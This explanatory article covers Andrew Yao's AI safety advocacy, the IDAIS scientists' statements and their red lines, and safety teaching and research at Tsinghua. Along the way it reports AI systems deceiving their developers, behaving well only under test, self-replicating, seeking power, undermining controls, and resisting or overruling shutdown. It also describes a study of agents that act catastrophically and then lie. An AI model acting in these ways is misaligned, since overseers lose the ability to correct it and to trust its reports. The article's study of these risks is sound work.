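# Andrew Yao and the training of AI safety researchers at Tsinghua and in Chinese academia

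## Who Andrew Yao is and why he says AI safety needs academic researchers

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智; Yao Qizhi in mainland spelling) is a theoretical computer scientist and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, he heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the College of AI, which teach some of China's strongest computer science students. He is one of the most prominent Chinese scientists to warn publicly about advanced AI. He believes AI safety has become its own academic field and urgently needs basic theory.

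Yao may to some degree be training China's AI safety researchers, but that conclusion is partly an inference, because he has mostly talked about AI risk in one set of speeches and about teaching in another.

### Career and posts

Yao comes from Shanghai. He moved to the United States in 1967 and won the Turing Award in 2000 for work in the theory of computation, according to Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, an interview for the business news service Yicai. The theory of computation is the study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. Some of Yao's work was in cryptography. In a 1982 paper he posed the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to find out which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. Theorists in cryptography first define exactly what "secure" means, then prove that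 a procedure meets the definition, under stated assumptions about which calculations are too hard for someone trying to cheat. This habit partly explains what Yao later found missing in AI.

In 2004 Yao gave up a tenured post at Princeton, sold his American house and joined Tsinghua. *China's AI application at forefront of the world* (2024), a profile in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes the experimental computer science class he started there in spring 2005. Soon known as the Yao Class, it began with 59 students picked from the first and second years of the whole university. He said at the opening that he wanted to train computer scientists of international standard, not ordinary programmers. He wrote the training programme himself, designed the courses and taught some of them. Former students remember that even when he saw a mistake at once, he would let the student carry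 on until they found it themselves.

Tsinghua went on to set up IIIS in 2011, an elite AI class (the Zhi Class) in 2019 and a quantum information class in 2021. It opened the College of AI on 27 April 2024 with Yao as its first dean. Yao (2025) told the college's undergraduates that he planned to recruit 50 full-time professors within five years and had found ten in the first year. He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute in his home city. He was still dean of both IIIS and the College of AI in June 2026. That month, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reported that he had signed the latest of several joint statements with foreign scientists.

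### What a dean can steer

A student who wants to work on AI safety needs a supervisor who takes the subject seriously, and later a job that allows them to continue. A dean can influence both by hiring professors and shaping the curriculum. Yao has done this for two decades, with students Tsinghua had already selected once. According to TIME (2024), his former students founded the software company Megvii and the autonomous-vehicle company Pony.ai, others hold positions at Stanford and Princeton, and Yao has set up four AI institutes across China since 2018.

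The talent pool Yao draws on matters more than it did in 2005. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Peking University and Tsinghua now lead a ranking of where elite AI researchers work, and that more of those researchers work in China than in the United States. Officials also listen to Yao. Xi Jinping replied to a letter from him in June 2024 and praised his teaching, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, counts him among the "key policy entrepreneurs" whom China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, has elevated.

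All this gives Yao the means to build up a field, but that field need not be AI safety. The careers TIME picked out are in commercial AI and at American universities, and a graduate who can build strong AI systems is free to do so without working on safety.

### Safety, security and anquan

AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Alignment is the narrower task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Operators can repair a badly aligned system if they can still switch it off, but otherwise the fault remains and may grow.

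Scientists do not always keep to these boundaries. In the 2023 joint statement in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Yao and the other signatories asked that advanced systems fit both their designers' intentions and society's norms and values. They made human control a separate demand. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, headed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

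The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Yao's remarks at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 exist in two English versions, and where Jin has "safety governance", GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025) has "security governance". Both translations are correct. A course or laboratory with *anquan* in its title may deal with hackers, leaked data or machines that escape control, and the only way to tell is to look at what it covers. Yao uses the word for all of these.

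### The case Yao has made since 2024

In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned in the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that companies were turning to systems that act and pursue goals on their own. The dangers they named included "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Yao was one of three Turing laureates at the head of the author list, and his Tsinghua colleagues Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin were also authors.

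A month later he gave the Global Times nearly the same passage as his own opinion, listing social harm, malicious abuse and AI "surpassing human control" in the same order. It follows the paper's abstract so closely that it hardly counts as an independent statement, but he was willing to repeat the warning in a state newspaper, in an article about a letter from the president. He added that China should develop its own research on AI governance, cooperate with foreign experts, and look ahead to the directions that will matter most in five to ten years. He wanted "technological means to control AI", not only rules.

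Yao made his main statement on 4 July 2024 in "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance", a keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which organised the forum, summarises the keynote in three paragraphs in *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024). Yao began by sorting the risks of advanced models into "information, physical, and biological intelligence risks, and existential threats". The summary doesn't define these categories, but they probably cover harm done through data and software, harm in the physical world, harm by biological means, and threats to humanity as a whole. That would fit the examples TIME reports from him, of future systems that carry out cyberattacks by themselves or help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

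Yao's more modest example was that large models tend to remember private data from their training, while research on protecting users is at an early stage. An engineer can delete a person's telephone number from a database by removing one row. If a trained model has memorised the number, there is no single row to remove, because the number is spread over a great many numerical settings. A stranger may still get it out with the right question. Yao wanted a core set of technologies for this problem. He also said that alignment and methods for evaluating it were urgent, and asked for a governance framework suited to Chinese conditions.

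Yao then said that AI safety governance had become a new interdisciplinary academic field, one that urgently needs foundational theoretical research if anyone is to build safe systems. He seems to have meant "interdisciplinary" broadly. At the same conference, he said that the risks to data call for governments, lawyers, economists and people from every industry as well as scientists, according to *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024). The "100 times" is Yao's phrase, not a measurement. Raj Reddy, another Turing laureate, remarked there that everyone worries about AI safety but nobody has a clear answer on what research to fund.

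By mid-2025, Yao had grown more pointed about the danger of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, quotes him from that June: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He made his point about theory most sharply in the Yicai interview that July. He told Jin that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) was arriving faster than expected. He said this made safety even more important, because safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees.

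Sorting illustrates what he means. A computer scientist can prove that a sorting procedure will put any list in order within a certain number of steps, even a list nobody has tried. No comparable proof exists for a large language model, so developers test it instead. Suppose they try 10,000 prompts chosen at random from ordinary use and see no dangerous answer. By the usual statistical standard, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which at ten million prompts a day would mean 3,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test. But an attacker looks for prompts that the testers missed, and a model capable of deception might behave well only while someone is testing it.

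Yao does not spell out why his argument means that AI safety needs academics. Companies own the strongest models and most of the computers. At the 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that American academics lack computing power, platforms and channels into policy, and that Chinese scholars play a larger part in AI governance. Theory is the branch of safety research least dependent on expensive machines, and any one company may not profit from producing it. That is a decent argument for universities, though one would expect a theorist to recommend this kind of work anyway.

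The harder objection is that a theoretical foundation that takes ten years to lay may come too late for systems that, by Yao's own account, are arriving early. Modern AI has advanced mainly by experiment, with theory some way behind, and Yao has partly conceded this. In March 2025 he told journalists that large models do not require the elaborate mathematics and physics that research in those sciences relies on, so newcomers can start frontier work fairly easily. *图灵奖得主姚期智院士:中国人工智能主力军是年轻人,这令人非常兴奋* (Fan and Su, 2025) takes its headline from his delight that young people are the main force in Chinese AI. But if a field is easy to enter because it needs little theory, its products will also lack the guarantees that theory supplies. Yao has not said how he would reconcile the slow pace of theory with the early arrival of these systems. One answer is that partial theory also helps, and both of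 the programmes he named in the 2024 keynote can deliver results piece by piece.

### Beneficial AGI

Tsinghua's summary gives only the names of those programmes, "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI", which Yao used as examples to introduce a "grand theoretical framework". The first name matches the work of Stuart Russell, who signed several joint statements with Yao and explained his idea for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

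Russell objects that engineers build machines to pursue a fixed goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, a capable machine will still pursue it effectively, and it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't achieve the goal while off. He proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and must learn them from what people do. If someone tries to switch off such a machine, it has evidence that it was about to do something unwelcome, and so a reason to let them.

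An example with invented numbers shows why a machine would defer to its owner. The machine can take an action worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it simply acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it first proposes the action to the owner, who knows which case holds and approves the action only if it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The machine therefore defers without a separate rule forcing it to, because deferring serves the owner best.

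The main objection follows from the same calculation. The incentive comes from the machine's uncertainty, so it shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. It shrinks faster if the owner sometimes approves bad actions and stops good ones.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring to an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
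|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | +6 | about 43% |
| 0.90 | +7 | +9 | about 18% |
| 0.99 | +9.7 | +9.9 | about 2% |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure it is right will overrule an owner who errs one time in twenty. This does little harm if its confidence is justified, but it can be confident about the wrong preferences. People act on impulse, misjudge their own interests and disagree with one another, and a machine that models this poorly can draw firm but false conclusions about what they want. Russell replies that designers should give the machine a starting range of possibilities wide enough that it never completely rules out the truth, and should have it keep learning. That is sound in principle, but nobody yet knows how to write down such a range for human preferences, or how to check that a large neural network holds one.

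### Provably safe AGI

The other programme's name matches the title of *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The programme is closer to Yao's field and to his complaint about missing guarantees.

People first write down, in a formal language, what a system must never do. An AI then produces a program and a mathematical proof that the program obeys this rule. A separate checker, short enough for people to understand completely, checks the proof line by line, and the computer runs the program only if the proof passes. This works because a proof is easier to check than to find. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it works, since a false proof will not pass. Nobody can directly read what a neural network has learned, so Tegmark and Omohundro hope that other AI tools will extract it and rewrite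 it as ordinary code, which can then be proved to obey the rule.

Critics answer that a proof covers only what someone has managed to define. For example, an engineer can prove that a hospital pump's software will never exceed a set daily dose of a drug, whatever the input, because that limit can be written as a formula. The proof doesn't show whether the limit is right for the patient or whether a nurse has loaded the wrong drug. A system that acts in the open world would need something like a formula for "never harm people", which nobody has, along with an accurate model of that world.

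Defenders of the programme mostly accept this and propose proving limited properties that engineers can state exactly, such as that a program cannot leave its container or that a chip will not run without a valid permission. Some Western researchers want to add an explicit model of the world and prove claims relative to it, an approach they call "guaranteed safe" AI. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate the model is. Limited proofs would still be worth having, and graduate students could produce them one at a time, but they would not prove that a general AI system is safe.

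### What he has said about training safety researchers

Yao has said what the field lacks and named lines of work that might supply it, but he doesn't say in any of these speeches that he is training people to do that work. He came closest before 2025 in his 2024 keynote, when he called for research but didn't call for researchers. In February 2025, at the Paris event where Chinese institutions announced CnAISDA, he pointed to the growth of technical safety teams across China, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

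Yao came closest to linking AI safety with the training of researchers in a speech to the College of AI's undergraduates on 24 May 2025. He urged them to stay for graduate school, which he called the "last mile" of talent cultivation. He said good doctoral training keeps able people in China and makes the country self-sufficient in science, and he thought that within five years no student would need to consider another top university. He listed the college's research areas as new theories and efficient algorithms, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other physical machines) and computing architecture, then said the college would also "pay attention to emerging fields such as AI security and governance". In that one sentence, from an excerpt that the college translated and published, Yao recognised safety as a subject for the college, though only one among many.

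Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on three of Yao's peers, suggests that some Chinese experts may speak about AI safety largely to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists, and that this is more likely when their engagement is recent and thin. Yao has returned to the subject year after year and has asked for specific kinds of research, so that motive seems less likely in his case. The essay also gives weight to what experts tell Chinese listeners when they aren't addressing foreigners. By that standard, Yao's talk to his own students is a better guide to his views. In it, he presented the purpose of training as national strength in science, as he had in his interview with the Global Times.

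On 17 July 2026, Yao gave another speech at the World AI Conference, a keynote called "Reflections on Talent Development in the Intelligent Era". If he thinks of his students as future safety researchers, this was an obvious place to mention it. Tsinghua University's *AI+Education Forum on "Reimagining the University for an AI-Driven Future"* (2026) summarises the speech in one sentence, which says that talent development should foster innovative thinking and strong execution and does not mention safety. Safety would have been a welcome subject, since Xi Jinping had called for measures against loss of control in his own address to the conference that day, according to MIRI. But the summary is only weak evidence that Yao passed over safety, because one sentence leaves out nearly all of a keynote and the forum was about education. The speech also can't be cited as proof that he connects talent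 development with safety.

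## What the scientists' joint statements ask for

In his speeches, Yao calls for research but names no budget. He gives figures in the statements he has signed with foreign scientists, five of which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. In these statements, he and his co-signatories ask for a lot of money for safety research, and for registration, audits and limits on what AI systems may do. They say almost nothing about where the researchers would come from.

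### How IDAIS works

Yao, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. Bengio is a Turing laureate at the Université de Montréal. Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), so two of the four conveners came from Tsinghua. They met more than 20 other scientists and governance experts at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Their statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

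The Safe AI Forum has organised the later meetings, each with different partners. Participants talk in private for two or three days. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists in Beijing and Venice spent the first day in discussion, turned it into a statement, and presented the statement on the second day, to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing and to a group of policymakers in Venice. In London, participants drafted and signed their text over three days, as Tsinghua IIIS reported. Presumably somebody brings a draft, since thirty people would struggle to write several pages of policy from scratch in that time.

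The signatories sign as individuals. The lists give their names and posts, and no university, company or government is a party to the statements. Some attendees don't sign. Li Hang's signature in Beijing did not commit ByteDance, where he is head of research, and Yao's does not commit IIIS or the College of AI. Yao's IIIS colleague He Tianxing, an assistant professor, signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Xu Wei, the institute's vice dean, signed in Shanghai.

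### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The Ditchley signatories warned about people misusing AI and about AI escaping human control, and added that even aligned systems could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits (IDAIS, 2023). Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that a system would not cross certain red lines. Any system that did cross one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy.

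That is hard to do with a model that anyone can download, because nobody knows where all the copies are. The signatories asked governments to create and preserve the ability to do it, but didn't explain how or define the red lines.

The signatories wanted leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". They also wanted a global network of institutions dedicated to this work. Of the five statements, this one contains the clearest request for public funding for universities.

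### Beijing and the five red lines

In March 2024 a larger group, co-chaired by Bengio and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supplied the missing definitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, which the signatories called non-exhaustive. They don't explain in detail how to check whether a system has crossed one, and the checks differ considerably because some lines concern a system's capabilities and others its actions.

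**Autonomous replication or improvement.** A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved and helped. The rule also covers building a new system of similar or greater ability. Testers can check for copying by putting a model on a sealed network with a copy of its own files and seeing whether it gets that copy running on another machine. Testing for improvement would mean letting it try to train a successor, which is much more expensive. Approval is hard to test. If an engineer approves hundreds of AI-proposed changes a day, it is unclear whether a human is still in charge of the improvement.

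**Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A tester would need to know what access a task requires, then check whether the system acquires more, such as extra passwords or money it doesn't need. Since this line concerns conduct, a passed test covers only the situations tested, so somebody would also have to keep and read records from real use. "Unduly" leaves much to judgement, because an assistant that asks for administrator rights may be seeking power or may only need them to install a printer.

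**Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers can give one group of volunteers the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and set both a harmless task that uses similar skills. If 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 without it, the success rate is 50% higher with the model, but a gap of this size could easily be chance. The signatories set no threshold for "substantially". A test on novices also reveals little about how much the model would help an expert.

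**Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Testers can build a replica of a company's network and see whether a model breaks in and reaches the valuable systems without human help. They then have to estimate what the attack would have cost a real victim, whose defenders might have noticed it.

**Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other four lines. If a model can do this, good results on the other tests mean little. One check is to train a model to hide a skill and see whether auditors who don't know about the skill can find it. If they can, that shows they can catch that kind of concealment, but a model that learned to deceive in another way might still get past them. Reading a model's internal workings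 would give more direct evidence, but researchers can do this only in part.

The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should show that their systems will not cross the lines. They listed "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as possible evidence. The last two are the kind of theoretical work Yao argues for. The signatories also wanted testing methods ready before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing a line.

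Two months later, Bengio and colleagues were blunter about the limits of testing in their *Science* paper, which Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024) reprints with a Chinese translation. They argue that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate dangerous capabilities but "cannot reliably rule them out", because a model that fails at something in a test may manage it in a slightly different setting or after further training. Anyone relying on a red line therefore needs a large safety margin. They propose that developers submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks stay within acceptable limits, as aircraft makers already do.

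### Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes agreements between national safety authorities on what to do in an emergency, safety cases for models above set thresholds, and research into how one state could verify another's claims about its AI. Early-warning thresholds would sit below the red lines so that regulators could act before a model reached one. The signatories also called for "deep and foundational research" to guarantee safety, which is close to what Yao had said in his keynote that July.

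The Shanghai meeting of July 2025, which Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted, dealt with deception and loss of control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements treated such risks as mostly in the future, while this one describes systems that already show a "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' controls. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines on behaviour that outsiders can verify, and investment in "safe-by-design" systems, which are built to be safe from the start rather than given safeguards later.

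At the London meeting of April 2026, the scientists focused on people who misuse AI. They predicted that within a year groups and individuals with few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They asked for testing before release under a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, and for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They treated loss of control mainly as a later danger, for which the cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

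### Money and people

| Text | Money for safety research | Evaluation capacity | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | At least a third of developers' AI R&D; the same proportion from governments for academic and non-profit work | Independent audits | Global network of research and governance institutions |
| Beijing, 2024 | At least a third of AI R&D budgets, from developers and government funders | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) and automated tests | Visiting researchers, conferences, workshops |
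| *Science* paper, 2024 | At least a third of AI R&D budgets, from large companies and public funders | Better tests; regulators with far more money and talent | International agreements and partnerships |
| Venice, 2024 | Global funds growing to "a significant fraction" of AI R&D spending | Well-funded AI safety institutes; independent audits | Safety as an area of academic cooperation, apart from rivalry |
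| Shanghai, 2025 | Investment in safe-by-design research, no share given | Safety tests by developers before and after release | International body for standards and verification |
| London, 2026 | Sustained government funding, no share given | Each leading country able to test for cyber and biological risks | Sharing of threat information across borders |

The demand for a third appears in three texts over eight months, but not in later statements. None of the three gives a calculation to support it. The *Science* paper comes closest to giving a reason, describing the share as comparable to what companies and funders spend on making AI more capable. It also counts work on ethical use, including the reduction of bias, towards the third, so a company could reach the target while spending little on research on loss of control. Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed the demand for a third at Ditchley and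 again in Beijing, has also proposed a share of 10 per cent. For a company with an AI research budget of $9 billion, a third would be $3 billion and 10 per cent would be $900 million. Companies might accept the lower figure, though it is still a large sum. In 2023, CHAI quoted Zhang only as wanting governments and companies to "invest heavily".

When the *Science* paper appeared, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion (University of Oxford, 2024). The comparison slightly overstates how underfunded the institute was, since the FDA has to oversee a vast number of existing products, but nobody could test the world's most advanced models thoroughly on $10 million a year.

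The *Science* paper estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. Publication counts don't measure spending, but a field that small would need many times more researchers to use a third of all AI research money. If a government spent $900 million a year on AI research and moved $300 million of it to safety research in universities, that would fund 3,000 doctoral students at a total cost of $100,000 each per year. They would need supervisors, and few professors work on safety.

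The full texts of the Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain no request that universities train AI safety researchers. Neither does the *Science* paper, nor Concordia AI's list of three Shanghai demands. The closest proposal in the Beijing statement is for visiting researchers, which would move existing experts around rather than train new ones. The Venice signatories suggested that AI engineers should have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. Universities would presumably have to teach this duty, but it would apply to all engineers and would not make them safety researchers. The London scientists suggested that vetted university researchers might keep access to dangerous biological models and data while others lose it.

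The omission may only reflect the audience. The statements are addressed to governments and large developers, who control funding and write the rules, and a dean who wants more doctoral students in safety can recruit them without a joint statement. Still, the IDAIS texts are evidence of Yao's views on research funding and regulation, but very weak evidence of any plan to train people.

### Have the statements changed anything?

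The statements have reached officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement from the organisers' side, reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing text, though hosts would be expected to respond politely. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate who has signed several of the statements, met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, who sits on the Politburo. Chinese standards experts have also cited the Venice meeting. Citing a meeting is far from adopting its proposals, but it is better evidence of influence than polite conversation, because standards can turn a general demand into a test that companies have to run.

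The red lines may have influenced a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The laboratory co-hosted that month's IDAIS meeting. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, among other things, and the laboratory tested 18 models against them. Concordia AI's list of these risks doesn't include power seeking as a separate item, perhaps because it is so hard to define. The framework also resembles those of Western AI companies, so any influence from IDAIS was only partial.

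Influence on the Chinese state is even harder to trace. The Carnegie Endowment links the origins of CnAISDA partly to Chinese scientists' presence in international forums, such as the Bletchley summit. MIRI records that Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" in a July 2026 speech. The Venice signatories had already proposed much the same, but similar wording is weak evidence of influence, since officials hear these ideas from many advisers.

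The statements are not binding, and rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement difficult to reach. Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that Beijing sees tests based on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while pledges that no outsider can verify do little to reassure Washington. The Venice proposals on verification were meant to address this problem, but researchers would first have to develop the methods.

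In September 2026 Zhang Hongjiang, who co-chaired the Beijing meeting and signed its text, said that safety funding was far too low and that some of the red lines had probably been crossed. Later IDAIS texts support his opinion on at least two of the lines. The Shanghai signatories described systems that already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, which comes close to the line on deception. The London signatories wrote that some AI systems can carry out cyberattacks that once took specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Whether that crosses the line on cyberattacks depends on how much of the work a human still does and how much damage follows, and the Beijing text sets no threshold for either.

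## What students can learn and research in Yao's institutes

The published curricula of Yao's two undergraduate computer science classes contain no course on AI safety, alignment or AI ethics. Students at IIIS and the College of AI can still learn about safety, but mostly by joining the research of the few professors there who work on it.

### The course lists

Four curricula give a fair idea of what IIIS teaches undergraduates, two for the Yao Class and two for the AI class (the Zhi Class). The older two are undated but refer students to the 2019 handbook. The Yao Class one has 153 credits and the AI class one has 150. The newer two are the Yao Class curriculum of 2023, with 151 credits, and the AI class curriculum of 2022, with 150. IIIS may have revised both since.

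| Curriculum | Total credits | Courses on AI safety, alignment or AI ethics | Nearest subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao Class, about 2019 | 153 | None | Cryptography (4 credits) |
| AI class, about 2019 | 150 | None | None |
| AI class, 2022 | 150 | None | Cryptography (4, elective); security technology in cyberspace (3, optional graduate course) |
| Yao Class, 2023 | 151 | None | Cryptography (4, one of several options); security technology in cyberspace (3, optional graduate course) |

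The cyberspace course has *anquan* in its Chinese title but is almost certainly about network security. Students who already have a graduate place can take it early, but it doesn't count towards their bachelor's degree. In the 2023 Yao Class, students on the computer science track choose three of five courses, one of which is cryptography. Those on the AI track must take 13 credits of machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing, and do a six-credit project that combines AI with another field.

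All four curricula include professional ethics and social responsibility among their aims. A compulsory three-credit course on morality and law comes closest to teaching them, but it is part of Tsinghua's political education and isn't specific to AI.

Course titles are a rough guide to what is taught. A machine learning lecturer can spend three weeks on alignment without changing the course title, and new courses take time to appear in a curriculum. In March 2025, Tsinghua was preparing an AI minor and 38 general courses on AI, according to Wei (2025), in *清华大学2025年将适度扩招本科生 重点培养“AI+”拔尖创新人才*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. A Yao Class student has 11 credits of general electives and could use some of them to study safety if any of the 38 courses covers it.

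There is also a decent case for leaving safety out of the first degree. Yao wants theory with guarantees, and students on both the computer science and AI tracks take abstract algebra, algorithm design and the theory of computation. Someone who hopes to prove that a program cannot leave its container needs that training more than a survey of current alignment methods, which would soon be out of date. But students rarely choose a research problem they have never heard of, and judging by the course titles, none of the required courses would introduce them to AI safety.

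The Yao Class curriculum sets aside the spring of the third year for exchanges abroad. Students have to choose a problem for their fourth-year work, which includes nine credits of research and 15 for a thesis, together about a sixth of the degree. What they learn about safety therefore depends heavily on their supervisor.

The College of AI does not appear to have published a comparable course list. Yao told its undergraduates in 2025 that the college would pay attention to AI security and governance, but the people it has hired are the best public evidence of this.

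### Safety courses elsewhere at Tsinghua

In April 2025, students could attend a short course on the safety of language models at the Beijing Institute of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (BIMSA). Qiuzhen College, Tsinghua's mathematics college, advertised it in *Safety of Large Language Models* (Tsinghua University, 2025). Alexey Zaytsev, a machine learning researcher who works on sequential data and whose methods Airbus and Porsche use, taught the course in English for graduate students and technical professionals who already knew machine learning.

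The course had five sessions, about 12 hours in total, held on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays from 16 to 25 April. Zaytsev planned two sessions on how language models work and how developers train them, one on detecting made-up answers and one on attacks, including poisoned training data. BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two different topics for the fifth. In the detailed syllabus it is alignment, covering training on human feedback, training on written rules, and the problem of supervising systems that people can't easily check. In the short list of lectures it is alternatives to the usual model architecture. If Zaytsev followed the short list, alignment got little time. BIMSA marks the video and notes as public, so students at IIIS could have followed the course without enrolling.

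Schwarzman College, whose English-language master's programme admits at most 200 students a year from around the world, offers a broader course, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is one of the college's professional ethics courses and approaches AI through philosophy. Its topics include surveillance, large models, driverless cars, brain-computer interfaces, military AI and arms control. One aim is to "prevent potential and existential risks, both technically and socially". Students give presentations and take part in discussions. The course description doesn't name a teacher or give the number of credits.

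Future diplomats at Schwarzman College can take a course that covers existential risk from AI, while the published IIIS curricula list nothing similar for future AI engineers. IIIS students could presumably sit in on some of these classes, but a student who must earn 151 credits has little reason to.

### The supervisors

Tsinghua University has posted short biographies of about 30 IIIS professors online, and only Lyu Kaifeng's lists AI safety or alignment as a research interest. Lyu graduated from the Yao Class in 2019, earned his doctorate at Princeton under the theorist Sanjeev Arora and was due to join IIIS as an assistant professor in autumn 2025. He studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, which is close to the kind of theory Yao has asked for. He is the clearest example of a Yao Class graduate who took up safety and came back to teach, though he appears to have developed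 the interest at Princeton.

Other professors have relevant backgrounds. Wu Yi, who graduated from the Yao Class in 2014, wrote his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, the main advocate of "beneficial" machines, and then worked at OpenAI for a year. His biography doesn't mention safety, and his choice of supervisor isn't enough to count him as a safety researcher. Song Yifan, another Yao Class graduate, works on secure multiparty computation, the field that grew out of Yao's millionaires' problem. Cryptographers like him know how to prove things about a system under attack, and could work on provably safe AI.

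Xu Wei, the vice dean of IIIS, built his career on distributed computer systems, data science and financial technology. His biography, which is probably some years old, lists only these fields. He has since supervised research on whether AI agents obey orders, which suggests that counting the biographies that mention safety underestimates how much safety research IIIS does.

Dong Yinpeng, an assistant professor at the College of AI, has worked in the area for much longer. He described his career in *对话清华董胤蓬：当AI开始主动攻击，我们如何预判风险？* (2026), a July interview with the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Around the start of 2017, shortly before starting his doctorate, he heard at a group meeting that noise too faint for people to see could make an image-recognition network give a completely wrong answer. Hardly anyone knew of the problem, and Dong took it up because he was curious about how machine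 and human perception differ. He spent the first years on algorithms for attack and defence, then from 2020 tested real face-recognition and driving systems. In 2023 he moved to language models, where the main worry was harmful content. Since 2025 he has worked on agents (AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own) and on what he calls frontier risks, such as deception and loss of control.

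There is little public information on where these professors' students go after a safety project. One student, Li Xiaojian, the second author of the paper on AI agents that Xu Wei supervised, gives a Berkeley email address, but this doesn't show what he works on there.

### An example: *Nuclear Deployed*

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would do something catastrophic without being told to, and whether they would lie about it afterwards. The first author, Xu Rongwu, was a student at Tsinghua. The paper came from IIIS, the College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all of which Yao heads. The team posted it in February 2025, revised it in March and published it in July in the proceedings of a leading conference on language processing.

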